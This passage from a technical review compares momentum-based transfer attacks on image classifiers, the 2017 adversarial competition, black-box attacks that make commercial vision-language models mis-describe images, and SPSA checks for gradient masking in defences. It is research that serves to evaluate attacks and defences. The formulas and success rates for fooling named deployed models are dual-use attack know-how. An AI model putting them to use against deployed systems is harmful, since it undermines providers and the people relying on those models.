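| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% | 54.6% | 40.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 54.7% | 50.9% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 68.2% | 75.7% | 57.8% |
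| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 60.3% |

The published averages include the surrogate, which accounts for almost half of MI-FGSM's eight-point lead over FGSM. MI-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images and FGSM on only 49.2%. On the twelve unseen models, MI-FGSM beat I-FGSM by 11.5 points but single-step FGSM by only about 4.5. Against DiffPure, MI-FGSM did worse than FGSM, with a success rate of 13.3% compared with 15.8%.

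### What the successors add to the momentum sum

The successors keep a running sum of normalised gradients but change the gradient that enters it. Write q for that gradient and ∇J(x) for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at image x:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + qₜ / ‖qₜ‖₁

In MI-FGSM, qₜ is simply ∇J(xₜ), the gradient at the current image.

#### A look-ahead point

NI-FGSM borrows an idea from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. The momentum sum will push the image further in its current direction anyway, so the attacker measures the gradient at a point in that direction:

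qₜ = ∇J(xₜ + α · μ · gₜ)

The attacker adds this gradient to the sum and then takes the sign step from xₜ, not from the look-ahead point.

Taken literally, the formula has the same scaling problem as the printed MDCS algorithm. Even after nine steps, the look-ahead would move the average pixel value of a 224-by-224 image by less than 0.0001. The measured differences between NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM suggest that the software rescales the gradients.

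Wang, Lin and colleagues thought the momentum sum contained too much old information to be a good guide to the next point. Their version of PI-FGSM looks ahead along the previous gradient alone:

qₜ = ∇J(xₜ + α · qₜ₋₁)

#### A correction from neighbouring gradients

VMI-FGSM adds a correction V to the current gradient. Its inventors call V the gradient variance, but it is a difference between gradients, not a variance in the statistical sense:

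V(xₜ) = (average gradient at random points near xₜ) − ∇J(xₜ)

qₜ = ∇J(xₜ) + V(xₜ)

In this form, given by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the two copies of ∇J(xₜ) cancel, so the average gradient of the neighbours enters the sum. If the attacker instead carries the correction over from the previous step, the cancellation is only approximate.

#### Samples along the previous gradient

EMI-FGSM extends PI-FGSM from one look-ahead point to several. At each step, the attacker:

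1. takes the average gradient q from the previous step;
2. places N points on the line through the current image in that direction, at xₜ + cᵢ · qₜ₋₁;
3. averages the gradients at those points to get qₜ;
4. normalises qₜ, adds it to the momentum sum and takes the usual sign step.

Wang, Lin and colleagues used N = 11, with the coefficients cᵢ evenly spaced from −7 to 7, so the points lie both ahead of the image and behind it. Transfer rose quickly as they increased N to 11 and more slowly beyond that. At the first step there is no previous gradient, so all eleven points coincide with the original image.

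#### A search for flat regions

PGN penalises the size of the gradient, since a small gradient means a flat loss. The attacker maximises

J(x) − λ‖∇J(x)‖₂

for some weight λ. Following the gradient of this expression requires H, the matrix of second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for an image. But the attacker needs only the product of H and u, where u is the gradient scaled to length one. Comparing gradients a small distance h apart approximates this product:

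Hu ≈ [∇J(x) − ∇J(x − hu)] / h

Substituting it into the gradient of the penalised loss, ∇J(x) − λHu, gives

q ≈ (1 − λ/h) · ∇J(x) + (λ/h) · ∇J(x − hu)

When λ is smaller than h, this is a weighted average of the gradient at x and the gradient a short distance downhill, so the sharpness penalty is another way to average nearby gradients.

MEF, from the 2024 paper on maximin expected flatness, uses an inner search to find points near the image where the surrogate's loss is low, and an outer step to move the image so that the loss there rises. Raising the lowest losses in the neighbourhood favours regions where the loss is both high and flat. To save computation, MEF reuses gradients from the outer step in the inner search.

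### Computation per image

These additions require very different amounts of computation. The table counts one gradient for each forward and backward pass through the surrogate. The VMI-FGSM figure is based on Li, Guo and colleagues' description of the attack, and the EMI-FGSM figure on Wang, Lin and colleagues' settings. The figures for PGN and MEF are lower limits based on how the attacks work, and sampling more points would raise them.

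| Attack | Where it takes gradients | Gradients per step | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original image | 1 | 1 |
| I-FGSM and MI-FGSM | Current image | 1 | 10 |
| NI-FGSM | Look-ahead point | 1 | 10 |
| VMI-FGSM | 20 neighbours, plus the current image if counted separately | 20 or 21 | 200 to 210 |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 points along the previous gradient | 11 | 110 |
| PGN | Pairs of nearby points | At least 2 | At least 20 |
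| MEF | Several sampled neighbours | More than 1 | More than 10 |

The 2026 benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients. VMI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by almost 16 points on unseen models, but it uses about twenty times as much computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues do not list the computation each attack uses, but they urge future papers to report it. Neither they nor the two other groups that ran large comparisons gave all these attacks the same number of gradients, though some narrower tests do compare attacks with equal computation.

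#### Averaging against variance tuning

Li, Guo and colleagues compared variance tuning, the correction used in VMI-FGSM, with plain averaging of gradients over noisy copies of the image. Both methods used the same kind of noise and 20 gradients per step. Plain averaging left the targets with lower mean accuracy across ten surrogates, under both L-infinity and L2 budgets. This is strong evidence that the benefit of variance tuning comes from averaging gradients, not from the correction. The result also fits the cancellation in the formula.

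Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found a similar distortion when they compared variance tuning with DIM's random resizing and padding. For images built on Inception v3 and tested on ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies per step succeeded 68.62% of the time, compared with 65.38% for DIM with one copy. When DIM also used 20 copies, it succeeded 76.46% of the time.

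#### What the extra gradients buy in EMI-FGSM

Wang, Lin and colleagues did not match costs in their main comparison, but PI-FGSM gives a useful intermediate point because it takes one gradient per step, like MI-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, their success rates were:

| Target | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | PI-FGSM | EMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 44.5% | 51.9% | 60.2% | 72.7% |
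| ResNet-101 | 36.3% | 41.0% | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| Adv. trained Inception v3 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |

On Inception v4, more than half of EMI-FGSM's gain over MI-FGSM came from a better look-ahead point, which required no extra gradient computations. On the adversarially trained model, most of the gain came with the additional samples.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tried sampling at random around the image. The resulting attacks transferred less well to ordinary models than those that sampled along the previous gradient, but slightly better to adversarially trained ones. The comparison somewhat favours EMI-FGSM because they tried ten widths for its sampling interval, while the formula for the random version fixes the noise at one step size per pixel value.

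To match EMI-FGSM's 110 gradients, it would be fairer to average MI-FGSM's gradient over eleven noisy copies at each step than to run MI-FGSM for 110 steps. Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM all converge within ten steps, after which transfer may fall.

#### Look-ahead with strong transformations

MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM need the same computation per step, so comparing them over equal numbers of steps is fair. Li, Guo and colleagues combined each with four random changes to the image: added noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, resizing with padding, and shifting. Over 100 steps at ε = 8, the target models' average accuracy was 42.46% with MI-FGSM, 42.45% with NI-FGSM and 42.42% with PI-FGSM.

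The look-ahead that gained 15.7 points on Inception v4 for Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore produced no measurable gain here. Random transformations already make the attacker take gradients at many different points, which may leave little for a look-ahead to add. An attacker who uses these transformations has no reason to prefer one of these momentum rules to another.

### Adversarially trained targets

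Momentum made almost no difference on the adversarially trained model in the 2026 benchmark. I-FGSM scored 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%, a difference of nine images out of 1,000. The gain from momentum was similarly small with randomised smoothing, from 26.2% to 27.4%.

Even the 40% figure overstates the attack's effect, because it includes images the model would have misclassified without it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, transferred images had practically no effect on two adversarially trained models, with or without momentum. The first model misclassified 22.2% of images with no attack, 22.1% under PGD and 22.6% under MI-FGSM. For the second, the rates were 18.6%, 18.6% and 18.9%.

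Momentum roughly doubled success against the adversarially trained networks in Dong and colleagues' tests, but those networks had ensemble adversarial training. The type of training also matters in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where a model trained to resist L2 perturbations misclassified 61.2% of PGD images and 64.9% of MI-FGSM images.

The choice of surrogate matters far more than momentum here. When Zhao and colleagues used RFA, an attack that builds its images on an adversarially trained surrogate, success on the first model rose to 62.0%. Perturbations that fool ordinary networks apparently rely on patterns that adversarial training has made the target insensitive to.

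### Later attacks and input transformations

Newer momentum attacks are not reliably better. Wang, Ge and colleagues observe that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM score below its 52.7%. AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign function with a smooth one and adapts its step sizes, averaged 36.3%, less than MI-FGSM. AdaMSI-FGM averaged 39.9%, just below NI-FGSM, although Long and colleagues had claimed an advantage over earlier attacks.

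Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, but comparing AdaMSI-FGM with VMI-FGSM is also unfair, because AdaMSI-FGM takes one gradient per step and VMI-FGSM takes more. AdaMSI-FGM's average success on the twelve unseen models was 34.9%, against 33.1% for MI-FGSM, which also takes one gradient per step. This gain is small, like those of AdaMI and MDCS, which are not in the benchmark.

The best attacks on ordinary models are not always the best on defences. MEF beat PGN by 11 points on the seven ordinary unseen models but by only 2.5 on the five defences. GRA, which also averages gradients from neighbouring points, had an overall mean of 67.9% but beat both on the adversarially trained model, with 49.7%.

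#### Changing the image before taking the gradient

Attacks that transform the image can also build on momentum. Adding DIM to MI-FGSM raised the published average from 38.3% to 49.6%. DIM still needs only one gradient per step, so the combination comes close to VMI-FGSM's 52.7% with about a twentieth of the gradients.

OPS averaged much higher, at 91.2%, or 90.4% without the surrogate. It applies random transformations to the image and random perturbations around it, and combines the resulting gradients. It reached 88.9% against DiffPure, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM alone, and 60.9% on the adversarially trained model. OPS was the only input transformation in the benchmark to beat MEF's 77.5%. The next best, L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step, averaged 76.4%.

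Differences in computation also distort this ranking. Admix, which blends a small part of another image into the input, averaged 56.6%, seven points more than DIM, but it normally averages gradients over several copies of the input. DEM, which does the same with DIM's resized images, averaged 68.1%. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that DIM beat Admix when both used the same number of copies.

The two evaluations gave different results for TIM, which makes a perturbation work when the image shifts. Zhao and colleagues ranked it close to DIM, but in the 2026 benchmark it averaged 38.8%, barely more than MI-FGSM. The software may explain the difference. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe a shortcut that smooths the gradient instead of shifting the image, and Li, Guo and colleagues found that actually shifting the image is more effective.

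### Agreement and conflict with an independent evaluation

Zhao and colleagues tested 23 transfer attacks with a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 16, on 5,000 images that their ordinary convolutional targets classified correctly. They ran momentum attacks for ten steps and variance tuning for 50 steps with five copies per step, so variance tuning used about 250 gradients, compared with ten for the momentum attacks.

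| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 78.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 49.4% |
| NI-FGSM | 87.2% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 31.1% | 83.3% |
| PI-FGSM (previous gradient) | 92.1% | 87.7% | 66.0% | 33.3% | 93.3% |
| Variance tuning | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 80.5% |

Both evaluations found that momentum improves transfer to ordinary models and that NI-FGSM usually adds a little more. Zhao and colleagues also confirmed the advantage of looking ahead along only the previous gradient, as success fell when they raised the number of past gradients in the look-ahead from 1 to 100. PI-FGSM changed the images less than MI-FGSM did, with an average PSNR of 26.0 against 24.9, so a larger perturbation does not explain its advantage.

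The size of the momentum gain is less consistent. On Inception v3, momentum added 12.2 points in Zhao and colleagues' evaluation and 19.7 in the 2026 benchmark. On the VGG networks, it added 5.4 and 21.4 points, respectively. The baselines also differ. PGD fooled VGG-19 72.7% of the time in one evaluation, while I-FGSM fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time in the other. Different pretrained weights, if the groups used them, would explain part of the gap. A high baseline also leaves less room for momentum to improve the result.

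The two evaluations contradict each other on NRP. Momentum raised success from 42.3% to 58.5% in the 2026 benchmark but lowered it by 29.5 points in tests by Zhao and colleagues. They attribute NRP's uneven performance to its training, which prepared it for broad, smooth patterns and left it weak against fine-grained noise. But this does not explain why MI-FGSM scored 34 points below NI-FGSM, whose perturbations look much the same. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither result reliably shows how momentum affects this defence.

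### Several momentum sums at once

A newer proposal changes how the attack remembers gradients. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AggMo-Enhanced Momentum Attack*, published in May, argue that one decay factor cannot capture patterns over both short and long runs of steps. Their method keeps several momentum sums, each with its own decay factor μᵢ, and combines them with weights wᵢ:

combined sum = Σ wᵢ · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

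If all the sums receive the same gradients, a gradient from s steps ago has a total weight of

Σ wᵢ · μᵢˢ

If an attacker averages two gradient sums, one with decay factor μ = 0 and the other with μ = 1, the latest gradient has a weight of 1 and every earlier gradient has a weight of 0.5. No single decay factor can produce weights that drop once and then stay constant. In MI-FGSM, using two sums requires more memory but no additional gradients, so it would take less computation than sampling neighbours.

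Li, Wang and colleagues report that adding their module to MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM significantly improves transfer. The February benchmark has no score for the module because their paper appeared later. A demanding test would compare the module with the best single decay factor. It would also add the module to an attack with strong image transformations, where Li, Guo and colleagues found that changes to the momentum rule made almost no difference.

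## Tests on models the attacker could not inspect

When researchers choose both the attacks and the targets, they can adjust one to suit the other. Success against a model that somebody else built and kept closed is therefore better evidence of a practical threat. It is also harder to explain, because an outsider cannot change one part of the model and hold the rest fixed.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

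In 2017, Google Brain organised a contest in which attackers could not inspect the models they targeted. It had three tracks, for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

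The organisers collected 5,000 new images for the final, labelled them with ImageNet classes and kept them secret. For each batch of 100 images, they drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 and passed the value to the attack. Each attack had 500 seconds per batch, so the competition, unlike the 2026 benchmark, limited how many gradients an attack could compute.

The attackers still knew something about their opponents. They received scores on a public set of 1,000 images in three practice rounds. Some of the best defences also consisted of a public network with extra protection in front, so an attacker could use the same network as a surrogate.

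#### Untargeted attacks

Dong and colleagues competed as team TSAIL and won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with μ = 1 on eight surrogates combined by logit fusion. Four of the surrogates were trained normally and four adversarially. Seven had equal weight, and the eighth, an adversarially trained Inception v3, had a quarter of that weight.

Sangxia Huang came second with an iterative sign attack without momentum. At each step, it distorted the image in several random ways, much as changes of camera angle would, and averaged the gradients over these distortions and up to seven surrogates. Later steps left out undefended surrogates that the image already fooled. The fourth-placed team, iwiwi, used eight classifiers to train a network that produced the whole perturbation in one pass.

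| Place | Method | Average success | Success against its hardest defence | Median time per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MI-FGSM, eight surrogates | 78.2% | 13.6% | 423 s |
| 2 | Sign steps with random distortions, seven surrogates | 77.7% | 34.1% | 421 s |
| 4 | Trained generator, eight surrogates | 76.9% | 13.5% | 76 s |
| 44 | FGSM, the organisers' baseline | 34.6% | 1.7% | 17 s |

The first two entries differed by 2,514 successes out of 525,000 attempts, or about 24 of the 5,000 images per defence. A different mix of defences could easily have reversed their order. Huang's attack did two and a half times as well against its hardest defence as TSAIL's did against its own, although these may not have been the same defence.

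Momentum was therefore not necessary for a top score. All three leading entries in the table used seven or eight surrogates, including adversarially trained ones, which suggests that the ensemble mattered more than momentum. The competition results don't show how much either contributed, because no two of the entries described differ only in momentum or only in the number of surrogates. The 44-point gap between TSAIL and the FGSM baseline combines the effects of momentum, extra steps and the choice of surrogates.

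The teams' own tests separate these effects better. Dong and colleagues attacked six models together and held out an adversarially trained one. Momentum roughly doubled success on the held-out model, to 37.6% for one Inception v3 and 40.3% for another. Huang held out the same two networks and reached 62.8% and 58.1% without momentum. Huang's images were somewhat easier, because only Inception v3 had to classify them correctly beforehand, while Dong and colleagues required this of all seven of their models. But the gaps of around 20 points still suggest that averaging over random distortions can help at least as much as momentum.

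#### Targeted attacks

TSAIL's targeted entry replaced the sign with a rounded value:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*) / std(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*))

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · Clip{round(gₜ₊₁)}

Here std is the standard deviation of the gradient's components, and clipping limits the rounded values to between −2 and 2. A pixel value with a weak accumulated gradient does not change, and one with a strong gradient changes twice as much as one with a moderate gradient. This rule keeps some of the information about size that the sign discards, as AdaMI and MDCS did several years later.

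TSAIL's entry won with a score of 40.2%. Huang was again second, with 36.9%, and the best baseline scored 20.0%. But the win was hardly a success for transfer, because TSAIL had seen none in its targeted tests. It instead attacked widely used public networks directly and relied on the defences to include them. It used two networks when ε was 4 and five when ε was larger.

Other teams also struggled to make targeted attacks transfer. FatFingers, which came third, found that images built on one network almost never produced the chosen class on another. Huang dropped random distortions from the targeted entry because they severely reduced success even on the surrogates. Every targeted attack in the final scored zero against at least one defence.

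#### The best defences

TSAIL also won the defence track, with HGD, the denoiser that later benchmarks use as a target. It learned to remove perturbations from 20,000 ImageNet pictures that the team had altered with FGSM and I-FGSM. The team trained it by comparing the cleaned and original images' features deep inside a classifier, rather than their pixels.

| Place | Defence | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy under its worst attack |
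|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HGD | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | Median filter and several adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes's entry | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Ensemble adversarial training alone, a baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The averages make the defences look safer than they were, because they include many weak attacks and all the targeted ones. At least one attack reduced HGD's accuracy to 11.8%. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy ranked only 24th.

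The second-place defence and the baseline both used Inception ResNet v2, a public network that was also among TSAIL's surrogates. The defending team randomly resized and padded each image and averaged the network's predictions over 30 such versions, which raised average accuracy by 15 points. Processing that the attacker's surrogates lack can therefore stop a perturbation from working even when the attacker has the network itself.

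The fourth-placed entrant, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, found a limit to this kind of protection. He tested a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value in a small window around it. The filter cut the error rate from 100% to 39% on images built on the same four adversarially trained networks that made up the defence, but raised it from 29% to 35% on images built on ordinary networks. It apparently disrupted patterns that closely fitted the defended networks but did little against perturbations transferred from other networks.

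### From class labels to captions

Commercial vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. They have no fixed list of classes, so attackers target the image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content have similar embeddings.

The attacker chooses a source image and a target image, then alters the source within the budget until its embeddings from several open encoders are close to the target's. The commercial model then describes the altered image. Another language model, the judge, compares this description with a description of the target image and gives a score from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold.

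This is a form of targeted attack, but success is easier than it was in 2017, when the classifier had to output one exact class out of 1,000. A caption can pass if it describes roughly the same subject as the target image.

### Patch momentum

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, February 2026) uses a form of momentum suited to this task. It builds on M-Attack, an earlier method that matches a random crop of the source to a random crop of the target at each step. The gradients from successive crops were almost perpendicular, so each step failed to build on the last or partly undid it. One cause is that even a small shift in the crop changes what falls in each of a vision transformer's patches.

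M-Attack-V2 steadies the gradient by averaging it over ten crops of the source image at each step. It distorts the target image less and adds two pictures with similar content as targets. It uses four surrogates chosen to cover different patch sizes, all from the CLIP family of models, which learn to match images with captions.

The remaining component, patch momentum, keeps a running average of the gradients from earlier crops, multiplying the old average by 0.9 at each step and adding a tenth of the new gradient. A pixel outside the current crops receives no new gradient, but the running average still holds one from earlier steps. The main version of the attack updates the image with Adam, so it is not MI-FGSM.

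#### Success on named models

The October 2026 revision of the paper added newer targets. The table gives success rates with ε = 16 and 300 steps. The first three rows come from the February version.

| Target | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% | – | – |
| Claude 4.0, extended thinking | 8% | 30% | – | – |
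| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 97% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

When Zhao, Li and colleagues retested M-Attack-V2 with 1,000 pairs, its success rate fell on every model, by as much as 15 points on GPT-6 Luna, but stayed above M-Attack's. The success rate also depended heavily on the budget, and was at most 20% on the three GPT-6 models at ε = 4. At ε = 16, people who knew that some images had been altered picked out 42% of the altered ones.

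Although the attack sends no queries while building an image, Zhao, Li and colleagues chose its surrogates partly by comparing results on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These older targets in the table were therefore not fully independent tests. The October results are a cleaner test because the surrogates date from the February version.

### How much momentum contributed

M-Attack-V2's gain over M-Attack reflects the combined effect of all these changes. To separate their effects, Zhao, Li and colleagues removed one or two components at a time and measured success on 100 image pairs.

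| Removed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 67% |
| Patch momentum | 96% | 66% |
| Averaging over crops | 92% | 66% |
| Additional target pictures | 93% | 62% |
| Averaging and additional pictures | 93% | 62% |

Without patch momentum, the attack succeeded on one fewer image out of 100 on each model, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Zhao, Li and colleagues call momentum complementary rather than fundamental.

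The October revision gives a less consistent result. Removing patch momentum lowered success on GPT-6 Luna by 12 points but raised it on GPT-6 Astra by 2. The drop on Luna is smaller than the 18-point spread between repeated measurements of the complete attack, which scored 58%, 72% and 76% on Luna in different comparisons with the same main settings. Varying the momentum coefficient between 0.2 and 1.2 had little effect on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

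#### Two ways to average

Averaging over crops may explain why momentum adds so little. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one crop and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two crops. Zhao, Li and colleagues give an upper limit for the variance when the attacker averages K crops:

variance ≤ σ² · [1/K + ρ(1 − 1/K)]

The derivation requires ρ to be unrelated to the size of the errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging over ten crops cuts the variance to 10%. A running average with a coefficient of 0.9 would by itself cut it to about 5% if the true gradient changes little from step to step. Either method removes most of the noise, so an attack that already uses one may gain little from the other. Testing this would require removing both at once, which no row of the ablation does.

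#### Other update rules

Zhao, Li and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with three update rules (plain sign steps, MI-FGSM and Adam), and the results also give mixed evidence on momentum.

| Update rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps without momentum | 98% | 46% | 90% |
| MI-FGSM | 96% | 57% | 87% |
| Adam | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Adding momentum to sign steps (MI-FGSM) gained 11 points on Claude 3.7 but lost 2 on GPT-4o and 3 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adam did best on all three. Adam combines momentum with adaptive step sizes, so its lead over MI-FGSM suggests that the step sizes matter too.

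#### Surrogates again

The choice of surrogates made a much larger difference, as it seems to have in 2017. With two CLIP encoders that use 32-by-32-pixel patches, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on Claude 3.7 and 59% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With two CLIP encoders that use 14-by-14-pixel patches, it succeeded 6% of the time on Claude and 92% on Gemini. In the October tests, adding two encoders from outside the CLIP family raised success on the three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points.

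Perturbation size may also have influenced the results, as it may have for MI-FGSM. In the February tests, M-Attack-V2 changed pixel values by about 11 on average (root mean square), compared with 9 for M-Attack. But size alone is not enough, since an older attack called SSA-CWA changed them by about 15 and succeeded on only 8% of images against GPT-5.

### The November 2026 retest

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (November 2026) ran M-Attack-V2 on six open models as a baseline for their own method in *Beyond Random Starts*. They judged success only by the models' answers, and the attack did not use the models' weights or gradients. On the first of three test sets, success ranged from 33.1% on Phi-4-reasoning-vision to 56.9% on Qwen3-VL, averaging 50.5%. The average was 49.7% on a second set of ImageNet pictures and 30.7% on pictures from ObjectNet, a dataset designed to control for biases in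 ordinary photo collections.

These figures are far below the 95% and 96% that Zhao, Li and colleagues had reported for two older open models, Qwen-2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. The two set-ups differed in several ways besides the target models.

| | Zhao, Li and colleagues | Shahgir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | Four CLIP encoders | Two CLIP encoders and DINOv2 |
| Source images | 2017 competition | ImageNet and ObjectNet |
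| Image pairs | 100 in the main tests | 1,000 in each test set |
| Starting point | Unaltered image | Random perturbation |
| Judge | GPT-4o, later GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Score needed for success | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The threshold probably accounts for much of the gap. Shahgir and colleagues instructed their judge to give a score between 0.3 and 0.5 when two descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar. Such a result passes only under the lower threshold. M-Attack-V2 averaged 0.47 on the first test set, so many of the failures may have fallen in this range.

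The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Shahgir and colleagues rescored the captions from another attack, PRAFAttack, with a second judge, GPT-6.1 Terra. The two judges ranked the captions similarly, but the second scored them 0.116 higher on average. This raised the attack's success rate on the first test set from 72.6% to 82.4%.

Two further comparisons suggest how much the remaining differences could matter. PRAFAttack succeeded 61.6% of the time with three surrogates and 72.6% with five. Replacing M-Attack-V2's random start with a perturbation from a trained generator raised its average success from 50.5% to 65.8%. Both changes had a larger effect than removing patch momentum did in February. The retest does not show what momentum contributed, because Shahgir and colleagues ran only the complete attack.

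PRAFAttack and M-Attack-V2 can be roughly compared on GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. PRAFAttack beat M-Attack-V2 on the open models when both used the same three surrogates. On GPT-6.1 Sol, however, PRAFAttack succeeded 31.9% of the time even with five surrogates, while Zhao, Li and colleagues reported 52% for M-Attack-V2 on their 1,000 pairs. This reversal shows that success rates measured with different images, judges and thresholds are a poor basis for comparing attacks.

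### Updates, hidden preprocessing and automated judges

An attack's success rate on a commercial model may not hold for that model's successor. M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% of images on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 8% on Claude 4.0 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao, Li and colleagues also changed the judge between these tests, but this is unlikely to explain changes of 58 and 77 points in opposite directions. Newer models are therefore not reliably harder to fool. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, which can make an old result impossible to reproduce.

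Nor can an outsider see what happens to an image before it reaches the encoder. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured how much this could matter by processing the altered images themselves before submitting them:

| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, light | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, heavy | 7% | 6% | 8% |

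Heavy purification almost stopped the attack, although at that strength it comes close to generating a new picture. If a provider cleaned images this way, its model would appear robust even if its encoder were not. The strong effect of patch size on Claude 3.7 could also come from either the encoder's design or resizing before encoding.

Automated judges make large tests practical, and they do not seem to pass many failed attacks by mistake, since the weakest attacks scored only 0% to 5% on most models. But GPT-6.1 Sol was both a target and the judge in the October tests, so it graded its own captions. A stricter measure counts how many keywords, chosen by people for the target image, match the caption. For GPT-5, the judge passed all 100 of M-Attack-V2's images, but only 79 captions matched about half or more of the keywords, and 30 matched all of them.

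## Simultaneous perturbation as a check on claimed defences

The designers of a defence can attack their own model both with its exact gradient, using PGD, and without it, using SPSA. If SPSA finds adversarial images that PGD missed, the gradient failed to lead PGD to them, so the defence has masked its gradients, whether or not the designers intended this.

### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Let L(θ) be the true adversarial risk of a model with weights θ, the average loss when an ideal attacker finds the worst image within the budget around every input. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so papers report L̂(θ, f), the average loss under a particular attack f. The model's obscurity to f is the difference:

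obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, obscurity is the share of inputs for which an adversarial example exists but the attack f doesn't find one. A model can be obscure to FGSM but not to PGD. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if it has low obscurity to some efficient attack.

Obscurity is as hard to compute as L(θ), but any second attack f′ gives a lower bound:

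obscurity(θ, f) ≥ L̂(θ, f′) − L̂(θ, f)

If accuracy is 60% under PGD and 20% under SPSA, the model's obscurity to PGD is at least 40 percentage points. If accuracy is instead 20% under PGD and 60% under SPSA, the lower bound is −40 points. That bound is uninformative because obscurity is never negative, so SPSA can reveal masking but can't rule it out.

Average accuracy can also hide a positive result. Suppose PGD fools the model on 60 of 100 images and SPSA on only 30, but PGD failed on 20 of those 30. SPSA looks much weaker on average, but its successes show that PGD missed at least 20 adversarial examples. The share of images on which only SPSA succeeds is a better measure than the difference between the averages.

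Uesato and colleagues also suggested checking two things before running any attack. The first is whether a perfect solution to the attacker's problem would fool the real model, since a transfer attack cannot guarantee this. The second is whether the loss is smooth enough for a gradient search, since rounding and very long computations can make it unsuitable.

### The defences tested in 2018

Uesato and colleagues used these questions to pick defences they expected to be obscure, including the two best entries from the 2017 competition. The results therefore show what can go wrong but not how often. For each defence, they reproduced the kind of attack its designers had used and then ran a stronger one.

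| Defence | Dataset and budget | Original type of attack | Accuracy | Stronger attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2 | Transfer from the undefended network | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Transferred FGSM | 75% | SPSA | About 10% |
| HGD | ImageNet, ε = 2 | Transfer from the undefended network | 75% | PGD | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 2 | Attack on 21 fixed resizing patterns | 36% | Gradient steps on the average loss | About 1% |

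#### Broken by SPSA

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so an attacker cannot compute a useful gradient through it. The original evaluation therefore attacked the network without the compression and then compressed the finished images. SPSA needs only the scores, so Uesato and colleagues could attack the compression and the network together, and accuracy fell to zero.

PixelDefend cleans an image before classifying it. It changes each pixel value by up to 16 to make the image more probable according to PixelCNN, a network that models what ordinary images look like. Gradients vanish when backpropagated through this long optimisation. The strongest attack in the original evaluation was a single FGSM step transferred from the undefended network, which was a warning sign of gradient masking.

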